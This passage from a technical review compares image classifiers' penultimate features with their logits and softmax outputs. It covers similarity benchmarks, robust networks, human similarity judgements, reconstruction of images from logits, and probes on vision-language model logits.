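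The argument from the weights also relies on assumptions that real networks may not satisfy. The logits depend on the lengths of the weight vectors, which a cosine leaves out. With leopard weights of (1, 0) and jaguar weights of (2, 1), an image's feature vector of (3, 0) points exactly along the leopard weights, but the logits are 3 for leopard and 6 for jaguar. The features of a class also do not have to point along its weights. They do under neural collapse, but then all the cosines between classes are equal. In the ordinary ImageNet networks described earlier, the class averages and the weights were only partly aligned.

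### Average probabilities and confusions

Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, compared average probabilities with confusion rates on CIFAR-100. For each true class, they averaged the softmax probabilities of a ResNet-152 over the test images and counted how often a separately trained ResNet-18 misclassified images of that class as each of the other classes. They left out the correct class, which would otherwise have dominated the comparison.

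| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, averaged over classes | 0.76 |
| Pearson correlation over all pairs of classes | 0.85 |
| Jaccard similarity, averaged over classes | 0.38 |

The Jaccard similarity pairs up matching entries and divides the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones, so it depends on the size of the entries as well as their pattern. If one network gives three wrong classes average probabilities of (0.04, 0.02, 0), and the other mistakes images for those classes at rates of (0.08, 0.04, 0), the cosine similarity is 1 but the Jaccard similarity is 0.5. Two networks with the same pattern of confusions but different error rates could therefore produce the low Jaccard score. Chance also affects the scores, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class and a single mistake changes a confusion rate by one percentage point.

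This comparison is between the outputs of two different networks. The scores show that one network's average probabilities can resemble another network's mistakes, but they do not show that either network's features have the same class structure.

Averaging also hides the differences between images of the same class. Adelöw, Gamba and Maki (2025), in *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification*, made this explicit by writing each prediction as

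f(x) = μ_k + δ(x)

where μ_k is the average probability vector for class k and δ(x) is the image's deviation from it. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the averages linked animals with one another and birds with aeroplanes. The deviations also varied between images. A class-level comparison uses only μ_k, so it misses which particular birds look like aeroplanes.

### Class distances from ten classifiers

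Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) connected readout weights to predictions in *How Far Is Too Far?*, a larger comparison of ten ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-50 and several vision transformers. They calculated the cosine distance between every two rows of each classifier's readout weights, put the ten tables of distances on a common scale, and averaged them to get a consensus distance for each pair of classes.

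They tested these distances on 1,137 photographs from which an image-editing program had removed the main object and filled in the background. Classifiers often identified the missing object anyway, presumably from its usual surroundings. When they were wrong, 25.5 percent of their top predictions were among the 25 classes closest to the correct one. Shuffling the correct classes among the photographs reduced this share to 2.9 percent. The share was at least seven times the shuffled level for all 35 classifiers tested.

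The consensus distances therefore predict which wrong labels are likely, although about three quarters of the wrong predictions fell outside the nearest 25 classes. Some of these more distant predictions reasonably described what remained in the picture, such as "seashore" for a coastal scene. The result may differ for ordinary photographs, where classifiers can use the object itself.

In a second test, Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from photographs of other classes, creating 953,862 images. Accuracy on the pasted object fell by an average of 14.5 percentage points as the consensus distance between the two classes went from smallest to largest. This may be because background features that raise the logit of one class also raise the logits of classes with similar weights, so an object gets more support from the background of a related class than from that of an unrelated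 one. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds, however, accuracy tended to rise with distance.

Bersch and colleagues then replaced the consensus distances with distances from other sources, without changing the images or the predictions. Three came from DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE, which are networks pretrained without labels. For each network, the researchers trained a linear readout on the fixed features and compared the readout's class weights. For two more, they used no readout and measured how similar the images of two classes were in DINOv2's features, using either each image's closest match or its five closest.

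| Source of the class distances | Rank correlation with the consensus | Fall in accuracy from nearest to farthest classes |
|---|---|---|
| Readout weights of ten classifiers | 1.00 | 14.5 points |
| Linear readout on DINOv1 features | 0.25 | 8.1 points |
| Linear readout on DINOv2 features | 0.24 | 10.2 points |
| Linear readout on MAE features | 0.56 | 12.5 points |
| Closest matching image in DINOv2 features | 0.43 | −2.2 points |
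| Five closest images in DINOv2 features | 0.43 | −2.1 points |

The DINOv2 rows are the most informative for comparing features with outputs because both distance measures use the same features. Distances between readout weights predicted the fall in accuracy, but distances between images did not. With the image distances, accuracy first fell and then rose to slightly above its starting value. Classes can therefore have images that are close together in feature space without having similar effects on the predictions. Training a readout selects the directions that separate the classes, whereas image similarity depends on every direction in which the features vary.

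The 35 classifiers did not include DINOv2, so this does not compare features and outputs within one network. Bersch and colleagues came closer to that by comparing each classifier's predictions with the distances from its own readout. Leaving out ResNet-101, accuracy fell by an average of 11.4 points with a classifier's own distances and 11.1 points with those from other classifiers. For ResNet-101, the fall was 24.3 points with its own distances and 10.9 with those from the others. Its distances also produced a fall of 20.5 points in the remaining 34 classifiers, so they were better predictors for the other classifiers too. The class structure in the weights appears to be largely common to different networks, so a good match between one network's weights and its mistakes could reflect the dataset as much as that network.

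### Agreement near a class boundary

A single correlation also doesn't show whether agreement varies across feature space. Kuntz, Plehn and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification*, examined this variation in particle physics classifiers that sort jets, which are narrow sprays of particles produced in collisions. These classifiers take lists of particles rather than photographs as input, but they also end in a softmax.

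In a classifier that distinguishes jets started by quarks from jets started by gluons, 64 internal features were compressed into two coordinates. One small network predicted the class probabilities from these coordinates, and another, the decoder, reconstructed measurable properties of the jet, such as its mass and number of particles. Each network defines a local metric on the two coordinates. The classifier metric is the pulled-back metric introduced earlier, extended to a nonlinear map from the coordinates to the logits. The decoder metric measures how much the reconstructed properties change when the coordinates change slightly.

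At each point, Kuntz and colleagues measured the agreement of the two metrics by treating the matrices as vectors and taking the cosine:

alignment = Σ_ij D_ij C_ij / (‖D‖ ‖C‖)

D is the decoder metric and C is the classifier metric. The score is 1 if the two matrices are the same up to a scale factor and 0 if they respond to completely different directions. If the classifier responds only to the first coordinate and the decoder responds equally to both, the score is 0.71.

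The first test used simplified drawings of the digits 1 and 7, which differed only in the length of the top line and the angle of the vertical line. Alignment was nearly perfect close to the boundary between the digits and broke down far from it. In the classifier for quarks and gluons, the metrics aligned over large regions. A third classifier separated jets from quarks or gluons, jets from Z bosons and jets from top quarks. Its alignment was very high along all the class boundaries and fairly high inside the Z and top regions, but much lower deep inside the quark-or-gluon region.

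Kuntz and colleagues attribute the misalignment in the digit example to the classifier's confidence. Far from the boundary, small movements barely alter the class probabilities, while the decoder still registers changes in the drawing. This explanation is incomplete for two classes. The classifier metric is then

C = p(1 − p) g gᵀ

where g is the gradient of the difference between the two logits. High confidence makes p(1 − p) small, but this factor cancels in the alignment score. The score can fall only if g turns or the decoder metric changes shape, so the directions that matter to the two networks must really differ.

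With three classes, confidence can change the shape of the metric as well as its size. When one class has nearly all the probability, the metric depends mostly on the contrast between that class and the second most probable one, so it has one important direction. Kuntz and colleagues found this in the quark-or-gluon region, where the classifier metric had one dominant direction and the decoder metric had two substantial ones.

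The decoder metric depends on the properties chosen for reconstruction and is not a distance between penultimate features. The compression to two coordinates may also discard differences present in the original 64 features. The study therefore suggests where to look for disagreement in an image classifier, but it does not indicate how much to expect.

In the digit example, Kuntz and colleagues traced a path from deep inside one digit's region across the boundary and measured its length with the classifier metric. At first the top line changed rapidly while the classifier distance hardly grew. Nearer the boundary, the angle of the vertical line changed in step with the classifier distance. Two drawings of the same digit could therefore look quite different and still be almost the same point under the classifier metric, while a similar change near the boundary could turn a 1 into a 7.

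## Comparisons between separately trained classifiers

Testing whether two networks with unusually similar features also give unusually similar outputs requires a collection of networks. Each pair of networks gets one score for feature similarity and one for output difference, and the correlation runs over the pairs. A correlation within one network isn't enough, because it compares images rather than networks.

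### How ReSi compares features with outputs

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built *ReSi*, a benchmark to evaluate 24 measures of feature similarity. Two of its six tests use the networks' outputs. For the vision part, they trained seven architectures on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes. For each architecture and dataset, they trained ten networks that differed only in the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training, such as the order of the images.

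Ten networks form 45 pairs. For each pair, Klabunde and colleagues calculated the feature similarity and three output differences on test images:

- the absolute difference in accuracy
- the disagreement between the two networks' labels
- the average JSD between their softmax probabilities

They then computed a rank correlation between feature similarity and each output difference. They set the signs so that a positive value means networks with more similar features tend to have more similar outputs. A value of 1 would mean that feature similarity ranks the 45 pairs in exactly the same order as output similarity.

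The tests use the vector that the readout receives, so they compare penultimate features, which the earlier correlations within single networks probably did not.

The tables below show two of the 24 measures. CKA compares the whole similarity matrix. Neighbour overlap, called Jaccard similarity in the benchmark, compares only each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. It divides the number of neighbours found in both networks by the number found in either. If five of the ten are shared, the image's score is 5/15, or 0.33.

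On ImageNet-100, the rank correlations were:

| Network | CKA and accuracy | CKA and labels | CKA and JSD | Overlap and accuracy | Overlap and labels | Overlap and JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.11 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-34 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.13 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| VGG-11 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.13 | −0.22 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
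| VGG-19 | −0.20 | −0.24 | −0.06 | 0.07 | −0.11 | 0.33 |
| ViT-B/32 | −0.26 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.07 | 0.25 | −0.18 | −0.30 |

VGG is an older family of convolutional networks. On CIFAR-100, many of the correlations were much stronger:

| Network | CKA and accuracy | CKA and labels | CKA and JSD | Overlap and accuracy | Overlap and labels | Overlap and JSD |
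|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −0.20 | −0.31 | 0.16 | −0.46 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| VGG-11 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| VGG-19 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ViT-B/32 | −0.17 | 0.52 | 0.81 | −0.19 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

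No measure did consistently well. On ImageNet-100, the measure with the highest JSD correlation varied by architecture, and no correlation exceeded 0.49. Klabunde and colleagues recommend neighbour overlap as the best general choice for vision, including for tracking output differences. CKA, the most popular measure, ranked eighth for vision across all six tests combined.

The accuracy test on ImageNet-100 gave results close to chance. Of the 164 correlations across all measures and architectures, 12 were significant at the 5 percent level, compared with about eight expected by chance. Four of the 12 had the wrong sign, meaning that networks with more similar features had larger differences in accuracy.

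### Later results on the same tests

Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, tried to improve on these scores with measures based on random walks. They convert a similarity matrix into probabilities of stepping from one image to another, with higher probabilities for more similar images. Their multi-scale measures use walks of several steps, so two images can count as related through images that resemble both. Their alternating-diffusion measures multiply the step probabilities from several layers to get one matrix for the whole network. Both kinds of measure then compare networks using CKA or distance correlation, a similar score.

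The table gives the highest correlation with accuracy difference on ImageNet-100 among the 24 original measures and among the six new ones.

| Network | Best original measure | Best new measure |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| VGG-11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| VGG-19 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.47 | −0.23 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

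Khandaita and Gerken describe their results as state of the art in several settings, and the new measures lead on four of the seven architectures. The gains for the two ResNets are only 0.02, and the new measures do much worse on the other three architectures. For output differences, the best new measure had a correlation of 0.54 with label disagreement among ResNet-18s, against 0.47 for the best original measure. No new measure had the highest correlation with JSD for any of the five convolutional architectures.

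The alternating-diffusion measures also require choosing which layers to multiply. Khandaita and Gerken used different layers for different architectures and tests. For ResNet-18, they used four layers spread across the network in the accuracy test but only the last two in the JSD test. Some of the improvement may come from this flexibility. A high score would still reflect several layers together, so it would be weaker evidence about the penultimate features.

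### Why ten random seeds make a narrow test

Klabunde and colleagues ran the output tests only on networks that differ just in seed, so that differences in architecture or training data could not confound the results. These networks are much alike, and the small variation among them makes a correlation harder to detect. Suppose that feature dissimilarity and JSD had a correlation of 0.9 across a wide variety of networks. If JSD varied only a tenth as much among networks that differ just in seed, and the scatter around the trend stayed the same, the correlation among those networks would be only about 0.20.

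Two details of the training probably narrow the range further. The vision transformers all started from the same pretrained weights, and every network trained on ImageNet-100 used label smoothing, which arranges the classes more evenly and so may remove some of the differences between runs.

Accuracy is a particularly noisy target. The ImageNet-100 test has 5,000 images. Suppose two networks have the same measured accuracy, but only the first is right on 7.5 percent of the images and only the second is right on another 7.5 percent. On a different sample of 5,000 images, their accuracies would typically differ by about half a percentage point. If the true accuracy gaps between seeds are also about that size, even a perfect measure of feature similarity could not predict the observed gaps well. Disagreement and JSD are less affected by this noise, because differences on individual images can't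 cancel out.

A small set of seeds can also produce high correlations too easily. The 45 pairs come from only ten networks, so they are not independent observations, although the significance levels in the benchmark appear to be calculated as if they were. If one training run goes badly, the nine pairs that contain that network are likely to have both the least similar features and the largest output differences. A measure that separates those nine pairs from the rest, but orders the pairs within each group at random, gets a rank correlation of 0.48. With two bad runs, the correlation rises to 0.71.

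Something like this may explain why the correlations for ViT-L/32 on CIFAR-100 are close to 0.9 for accuracy, labels and JSD alike. This pattern would arise if a few of the ten runs were clearly worse than the rest. The scores would then show that the measures can identify a poor run, but not that they can rank ten equally good networks by output similarity.

### Whether weak correlations are the measure's fault

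ReSi uses output differences to grade the measures, so it counts a low correlation against the measure. Similar features may in fact go with similar outputs, and CKA or neighbour overlap may just be poor at detecting similar features. Anyone who uses these correlations to draw conclusions about networks has to address that possibility. But features can also differ in ways that the readout ignores, so even a measure that captured every difference in features could fail to predict the outputs. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that when predictions differ, the cause may lie in the classifier instead of the features.

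Comparing measures that ignore different transformations of the features helps to separate the two readings. Permutation Procrustes measures how far apart two networks' features are after only reordering them. Orthogonal Procrustes first finds the best rotation or reflection. Eigenspace overlap ignores every invertible linear transformation. The table shows how these measures and CKA correlate with JSD for ViT-L/32.

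| Measure | Changes it ignores | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation Procrustes | Reordering of features | 0.95 | −0.06 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform rescaling | 0.88 | −0.15 |
| CKA | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform rescaling | 0.89 | −0.07 |
| Eigenspace overlap | Any invertible linear change | 0.94 | −0.28 |

On CIFAR-100 the four measures largely agree about which pairs of networks are most alike, despite their different invariances. On ImageNet-100 all four fail, with the same architecture. A flaw in one measure could not produce this pattern. The more likely cause is the set of networks: the ten runs on CIFAR-100 probably differ in ways large enough for almost any measure to notice. (Not quite any. A measure based on linear regression had a correlation of −0.31 there.)

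Another of ReSi's tests supports this explanation, because measures that could barely rank seeds easily distinguished networks that had learned to rely on different cues. Klabunde and colleagues added a coloured dot to each training image. For one group of networks, the dot's colour always indicated the correct class; for another it did so in 75 percent of the images, and for a third it was random. They then tested whether two networks from the same group had more similar features than two from different groups, using test images with random dots. The score is the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.29 for guessing. On ImageNet-100, CKA and neighbour overlap both scored 1.00 for six of the seven architectures, and 0.87 and 0.90 respectively for the seventh, ViT-L/32.

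The objection still partly holds where the differences between networks are small. For the ResNet-18s on ImageNet-100, correlations with JSD ranged from −0.41 to 0.45 depending on the measure. Someone using only one measure could have concluded that similar features go with similar probabilities, that they go with different probabilities, or that the two are unrelated.

### Robust networks with similar features and different predictions

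In 2022, Jones and colleagues reported that adversarially robust networks have highly similar features even when their architectures and training settings differ. They proposed that robustness makes networks for a given task converge, so that studying one would reveal a good deal about the others. They relied mostly on CKA and ImageNet.

In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) checked whether the predictions converge too. They compared seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet, including ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16, and tested networks on ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10. The robust versions were trained on images altered to mislead them. The largest alteration allowed, ε, is measured as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. It ranges from 0 for ordinary training to 3 for the most robust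 ImageNet networks.

On ImageNet, features became more similar as ε increased, by all four measures that Klabunde and colleagues used: CKA, orthogonal Procrustes, neighbour overlap, and a measure that compares the features' topology. These measures all ignore rotation, reflection, shift and uniform rescaling, so their agreement covers a narrower range of invariances than the ReSi comparison. But they capture different aspects of the geometry, since neighbour overlap is local and CKA is global. On ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10, only neighbour overlap rose significantly with robustness.

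On ImageNet, as networks became more robust, their features became more similar, but their predicted labels for ordinary images agreed less on average. The JSD between their softmax probabilities also varied more from one pair of networks to another.

Part of the fall in agreement could come from lower accuracy, because robust training makes networks worse on ordinary images. ResNet-50 went from 75.8 percent at ε = 0 to 62.8 percent at ε = 3, and a wider version of it (Wide ResNet-50-2) from 77.0 to 66.9 percent. These accuracies limit how often the two networks can agree:

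| Training | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ε = 0) | 52.8% | 98.8% |
| Most robust (ε = 3) | 29.7% | 95.9% |

The highest possible agreement hardly changes, so accuracy does not force the networks to disagree more. Klabunde and colleagues make this argument for all their networks, whose observed agreement stayed well below the limit. They also report that agreement rises with robustness when they measure it relative to the range between the lowest and highest possible values. They give this result less weight because the lower limit assumes that the networks' correct answers overlap as little as possible, which is unlikely. Whether robust networks agree less therefore depends partly on the baseline, but they clearly disagree far more than one would expect from the similarity of their features.

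The result also depends on which images are used. Klabunde and colleagues altered a picture of one class until its penultimate features in a given network nearly matched those of a target picture from another class. The altered picture, which they call an inverted image, contains mainly those properties of the target that the network responds to. On these images, more robust networks assigned the same label more often and gave more similar probabilities. Robust networks thus seem to respond to more of the same visual properties, although this doesn't make them assign the same labels to ordinary photographs.

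### Images on which the networks disagree

Two robust networks might label some images differently because their features for those images are very different, even if their features for most images are similar. An average over all images could hide this. Klabunde and colleagues tested this explanation on the ImageNet networks with ε = 3 by calculating feature similarity separately for images that the networks labeled the same and images that they labeled differently.

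The features were more similar on the images where the networks disagreed, as measured by CKA, Procrustes and the topological measure. Neighbour overlap was slightly lower on those images, but the medians differed by less than one of an image's ten nearest neighbours. Dissimilar features therefore can't account for most of the disagreement.

Suppose one network gives an image logits of 3.1 for leopard and 3.0 for jaguar, and another gives it 3.0 and 3.1. The labels differ, but the image's features may be almost identical in the two networks. A second image has logits of 10 for leopard and 0 for jaguar in one network, and 6 and 0 in the other. Its features may differ much more, but both networks label it a leopard. With only these two classes, the JSD between the networks' softmax probabilities is about 0.001 for each image, so the probabilities nearly agree on both. Images that two networks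 label differently are likely to lie near a class boundary in at least one of them, where a small difference is enough to change the label.

The number of images may also affect the similarity scores, because uncorrected CKA tends to be higher for small sets and Procrustes can align them more easily. If the networks disagreed on fewer images than they agreed on, some of the extra similarity could be a statistical artefact. This would weaken the claim that features are more similar on images where the networks disagree, but it would not show that those features are clearly dissimilar.

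Klabunde and colleagues identify the readout as the cause. They kept the features of the ε = 3 networks fixed and replaced each network's readout with a new linear one trained on the ordinary ImageNet training images. Pairs of these networks then agreed more often than before, and more often than pairs of non-robust networks with their original readouts, even though the new readouts were less accurate and lower accuracy normally reduces agreement. The exceptions were pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new readout performed poorly.

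Their explanation relies on earlier research, which found that layers near the input settle first during training and layers near the output settle last. If so, the readouts of two robust networks receive similar features only near the end of training, and may not have time to reach similar solutions.

The experiment gives good evidence that the original readouts contributed to the disagreement. It gives weaker evidence for the claim about timing, because the training images also differed. The new readouts trained on ordinary images, while the originals had trained on adversarially altered ones. Training new readouts for the same length of time on altered images would help separate the two explanations.

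### Comparing decisions directly

We can compare only the part of the features that a decision would use, rather than all of them. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) did this in *Quantifying Task-Relevant Representational Similarity Using Decision Variable Correlation*. A decision variable is a single number that places an image on a scale between two classes. In the miniature cat-and-dog classifier, it would depend on h₁ alone, so images A and B would have the same value despite their distance in feature space.

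Qian and colleagues decoded such decisions from the features of image classifiers and from recordings in V4 and IT, two areas of the monkey visual cortex. They then correlated the decisions of two networks, two monkeys, or a network and a monkey, image by image. The decisions of two networks were about as similar as those of two monkeys, but those of a network and a monkey were less similar. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were less similar to the monkeys. Adversarial training made the networks much more similar to one another but no more similar to the monkeys.

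The increase among robust networks fits the experiment with new readouts. In both cases, the researchers fitted a new decision rule to the features, and robust networks were more alike by that measure than by their own labels. As with any probe, though, the network's actual readout may use different information from the fitted rule.

Other researchers compare networks in prediction space, without using their features. Each network is a single point whose coordinates are its softmax probabilities for every class on every image. With 50,000 images and ten classes, the space has 500,000 coordinates. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2024), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, followed many networks through this space as they trained. The networks differed in architecture, size, training method and initial weights, yet their paths lay close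 to the same low-dimensional surface. Architecture visibly affected the path, but the other choices had little effect. Larger networks followed a similar path to smaller ones and moved along it faster.

Some of this common structure is unsurprising, because every network that learns the labels ends near the same point on the training images, where each correct class has a probability of 1. The networks' similar paths to that point are more informative. A few dimensions can also describe most of the movement but leave out smaller differences, such as which wrong class gets the highest probability for a particular photograph.

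Similar routes through prediction space don't imply similar features either. Ramesh, Mao and colleagues (2023) used the same approach in *A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks* and noted that two models with different internal features can be at zero distance from each other. The two miniature classifiers that differ only in the scale of h₂ are an example, since their probabilities are identical.

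## Tests of the information and usefulness of each space

Choosing between the two spaces requires a criterion other than how far they disagree. Researchers have tested which space better matches people's judgements of similarity, which works better for new classification tasks, how much information about the image the logits retain, and which measurements predict failure. The better space depends on the criterion, sometimes even within a single network.

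### Matching people's sense of similarity

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared networks with people on an odd-one-out task, in which they pick the photograph least like the other two in a set of three. The photographs came from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 kinds of object. The human answers came from an earlier study, in which 5,301 people gave 1.46 million answers.

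For each set of three images, Muttenthaler and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of every pair and counted the image outside the most similar pair as the network's odd one out. Guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. The highest achievable score is about 67.2 percent, because people disagree about sets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra.

For networks trained with the ordinary softmax loss, the logits consistently matched people better than the penultimate features did. With other losses, the features often did better. The first column of scores below is for whichever layer did better, which is the logits for the two ordinary softmax networks. The second is for the penultimate features after a fitted linear transformation.

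| Network | Better layer, no fitting | Penultimate features, fitted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary softmax | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| ResNet-50, dropout | 51.3% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-50, logit penalty | 47.7% | 54.2% |
| ResNet-50, cosine softmax | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| VGG-13, ordinary softmax | 52.2% | 55.8% |
| ViT-B/16, sigmoid loss | 38.3% | 50.5% |

The advantage of the logits in ordinary softmax networks also appeared in two smaller datasets, one of 118 photographs and the other of 144. For each dataset, 20 people had arranged the photographs on a screen, placing more similar ones closer together.

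These results are for logits rather than softmax probabilities, so they depend partly on the constant shared by all the logits, which the softmax ignores. They also date from 2022, before many current vision models existed.

Across all the models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the odd-one-out score was only 0.10, so better classifiers did not match human choices noticeably better. The format of the task does not explain the weak correlation, because Muttenthaler and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 on a similar task built from the broad categories of CIFAR-100, where a trial might show two vehicles and an animal.

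### Why the order reverses for new tasks

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested how well each layer transfers to other datasets. They took 16 ImageNet classifiers trained with the ordinary softmax loss and trained new linear classifiers on each layer for 12 datasets, including food, birds, cars, aircraft and scenes. The penultimate features gave higher accuracy than the logits for nearly every combination of network and dataset.

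One network can produce both results. Suppose, for example, that its three features measure how animal-like an image is, how vehicle-like it is and how much grass it contains, and that its two logits are the first two features.

| Image | Features | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | (2, 0, 3) | (2, 0) |
| Cat on a carpet | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Lorry on grass | (0, 2, 3) | (0, 2) |

The dog and the lorry have the most similar features, with a cosine similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for the dog and the cat, so the cat is the odd one out. The dog and the cat have identical logits, so the lorry is the odd one out in the logits, and most people would also choose it. But if the new task is to detect grass, a classifier trained on the features can do this perfectly, while one trained on the logits cannot tell the dog from the cat.

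The odd-one-out test uses distances without reweighting the directions in the space. A readout that shrinks irrelevant directions improves those distances, even though it removes information. In a transfer test, the new classifier learns its own weights and can ignore irrelevant directions, so removing them beforehand doesn't help.

In fact, a linear classifier on the features can copy any linear classifier on the logits. If the new classifier has weights V, then

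Vz = V(Wh + b) = (VW)h + Vb

which is a linear function of h. The reverse holds only if the readout erases nothing. Even then, the logits can be harder to use. To recover a direction that the readout shrinks to a twentieth of its length, a classifier on the logits needs weights 20 times as large, and the penalty on large weights in these experiments discourages that. The features still don't have to win every time, since a classifier with more inputs can overfit a small dataset.

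The fitted scores support this explanation. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a square matrix M to each layer so that inner products between the transformed vectors predicted people's choices. If S_ij is the inner product for images i and j, the predicted probability that people find i and j the most similar pair is

exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

They fitted M on about 433,000 sets of three and tested it on about 54,000 sets of other objects. After fitting, the penultimate features nearly always matched people's choices better than the logits did. Reweighting directions therefore reversed the order of the two spaces on the human task itself. The features already contained the information needed to predict people's choices, but their raw distances gave too much weight to other information.

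The reason the logits lose their advantage under other losses is less clear. One possible reason, in the case of label smoothing, is that it weakens the resemblances between classes in the logits. The label-smoothed ResNet-50 scored only 45.8 percent with its better layer. But cosine softmax spaced the class averages even more evenly in the earlier comparison of losses, and it still had the highest score of any ResNet-50 in the table. Its features also transferred much worse than ordinary softmax features, so the two criteria can favour different networks as well as different layers.

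### Images rebuilt from logits

Logits are a function of the features, so they can't contain more information about an image than the features do. To test how much they do contain, Teterwak and colleagues rebuilt photographs from the logits of three ImageNet classifiers.

Their generator turns the 1,000 logits and 120 random numbers into a picture of 64 × 64 pixels, or 12,288 colour values. A second network, the discriminator, estimates whether a picture looks real and whether it fits the logits. The two networks train against each other on ImageNet's training images, and the tests use photographs not used in training.

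The rebuilt pictures generally preserved colours, textures and the type of background. They did not preserve whether the scene faced left or right, exactly where things were, or how many objects of each kind there were. For example, a rebuilt picture of several hockey players might show a different number of players. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that the classifiers lost orientation and position because their training included mirrored and shifted copies of each image.

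Reconstructions from an adversarially trained ResNet-152 were better than those from an ordinary one. Four people compared pairs of reconstructions for 64 images and chose the one from the adversarially trained network 76.5 percent of the time. The adversarially trained network also scored better on an automatic measure of perceptual distance, with 0.314 against 0.376 for the ordinary one, where lower is better. People had almost no preference between reconstructions from an ordinary ResNet-152 and those from an ordinary Inception-v3.

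Earlier researchers also obtained better reconstructions from adversarially trained networks, but they searched for a matching image by following the classifier's gradients. Their success could have been due to more helpful gradients rather than richer features. The generator doesn't use the classifier's gradients, so this result is better evidence that the logits themselves differ. Still, both sets of logits might contain similar detail that the generator can extract more easily from one set.

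A detail missing from a reconstruction is weaker evidence about what the logits contain than a preserved one. When Teterwak and colleagues retrained an older reconstruction method on the same adversarially trained logits, it recovered colour and texture but often lost the shapes of objects. People preferred the newer method in 87.5 percent of comparisons. Both methods used the same logits, so the lost shapes were a failure of the older method. Preserved details can also mislead, because a generator that has learned what photos of dogs usually look like can add a plausible lawn without using the logits. The best evidence comes from preserved details that vary within a class, such as the colour of a particular dog.

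### Probing the logits of vision-language models

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, trained linear probes on the logits of three vision-language models. These models answer questions about pictures in text, so they have one logit for each token (a word or part of a word) in their vocabulary rather than one for each image class. The results may not carry over to image classifiers, because a vocabulary can include words for colours and shapes that a list of classes lacks.

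Each model received a picture and a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", and had to answer in one word. The probes' task was to predict properties of the object from the logits for that word. Many of the pictures came from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects each. The table gives the accuracy for Llama-3.2-11B, with the best layer of internal features for comparison. The middle column uses about 40 logits, one for each of the model's layers, and the next column uses five times as many.

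| Property of the object | Guessing | Top 2 logits | About 40 logits | About 200 logits | Best internal layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Shape | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Material | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Size | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The top two logits, which correspond to "yes" and "no", contain very little information about the object. About 200 logits contain nearly as much as the best internal layer, but they contain less about the other objects in the scene. Probes estimating the number of other objects had an average error of 0.73 from the internal layer and 1.01 from 200 logits, compared with 2.00 for the baseline.

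Some of this information could come from the question instead of the picture, since the question always includes the object's shape and often its colour. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated the properties mentioned in the question from the rest. The probes did better on the mentioned properties, but they also predicted the others better than chance.

Fedzechkina and colleagues also added noise to the pictures, which often changed the models' answers. For Llama, a probe on the top two logits identified the type of noise with an accuracy of 0.51, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Their description of the noise as highly predictable from these logits therefore seems too strong.

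Fedzechkina and colleagues note that a successful probe on outputs, like one on features, doesn't show that the model uses the information. The same is true of an image classifier. Suppose one leopard image has logits of (9, 3, 1) for leopard, jaguar and lorry, and another has (9, 1, 3). A probe can tell the two images apart, but the classifier gives both the same label with the same confidence. Teterwak and colleagues found information about brightness in the constant shared by all the logits, which is a more extreme case because changing that constant can't affect any probability.

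### Low-level properties in late layers

In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) conclude that classifiers discard information about simple visual properties in their final layers. This seems at first to contradict the reconstructions, because Teterwak and colleagues recovered colour and texture from the logits, which come even later.

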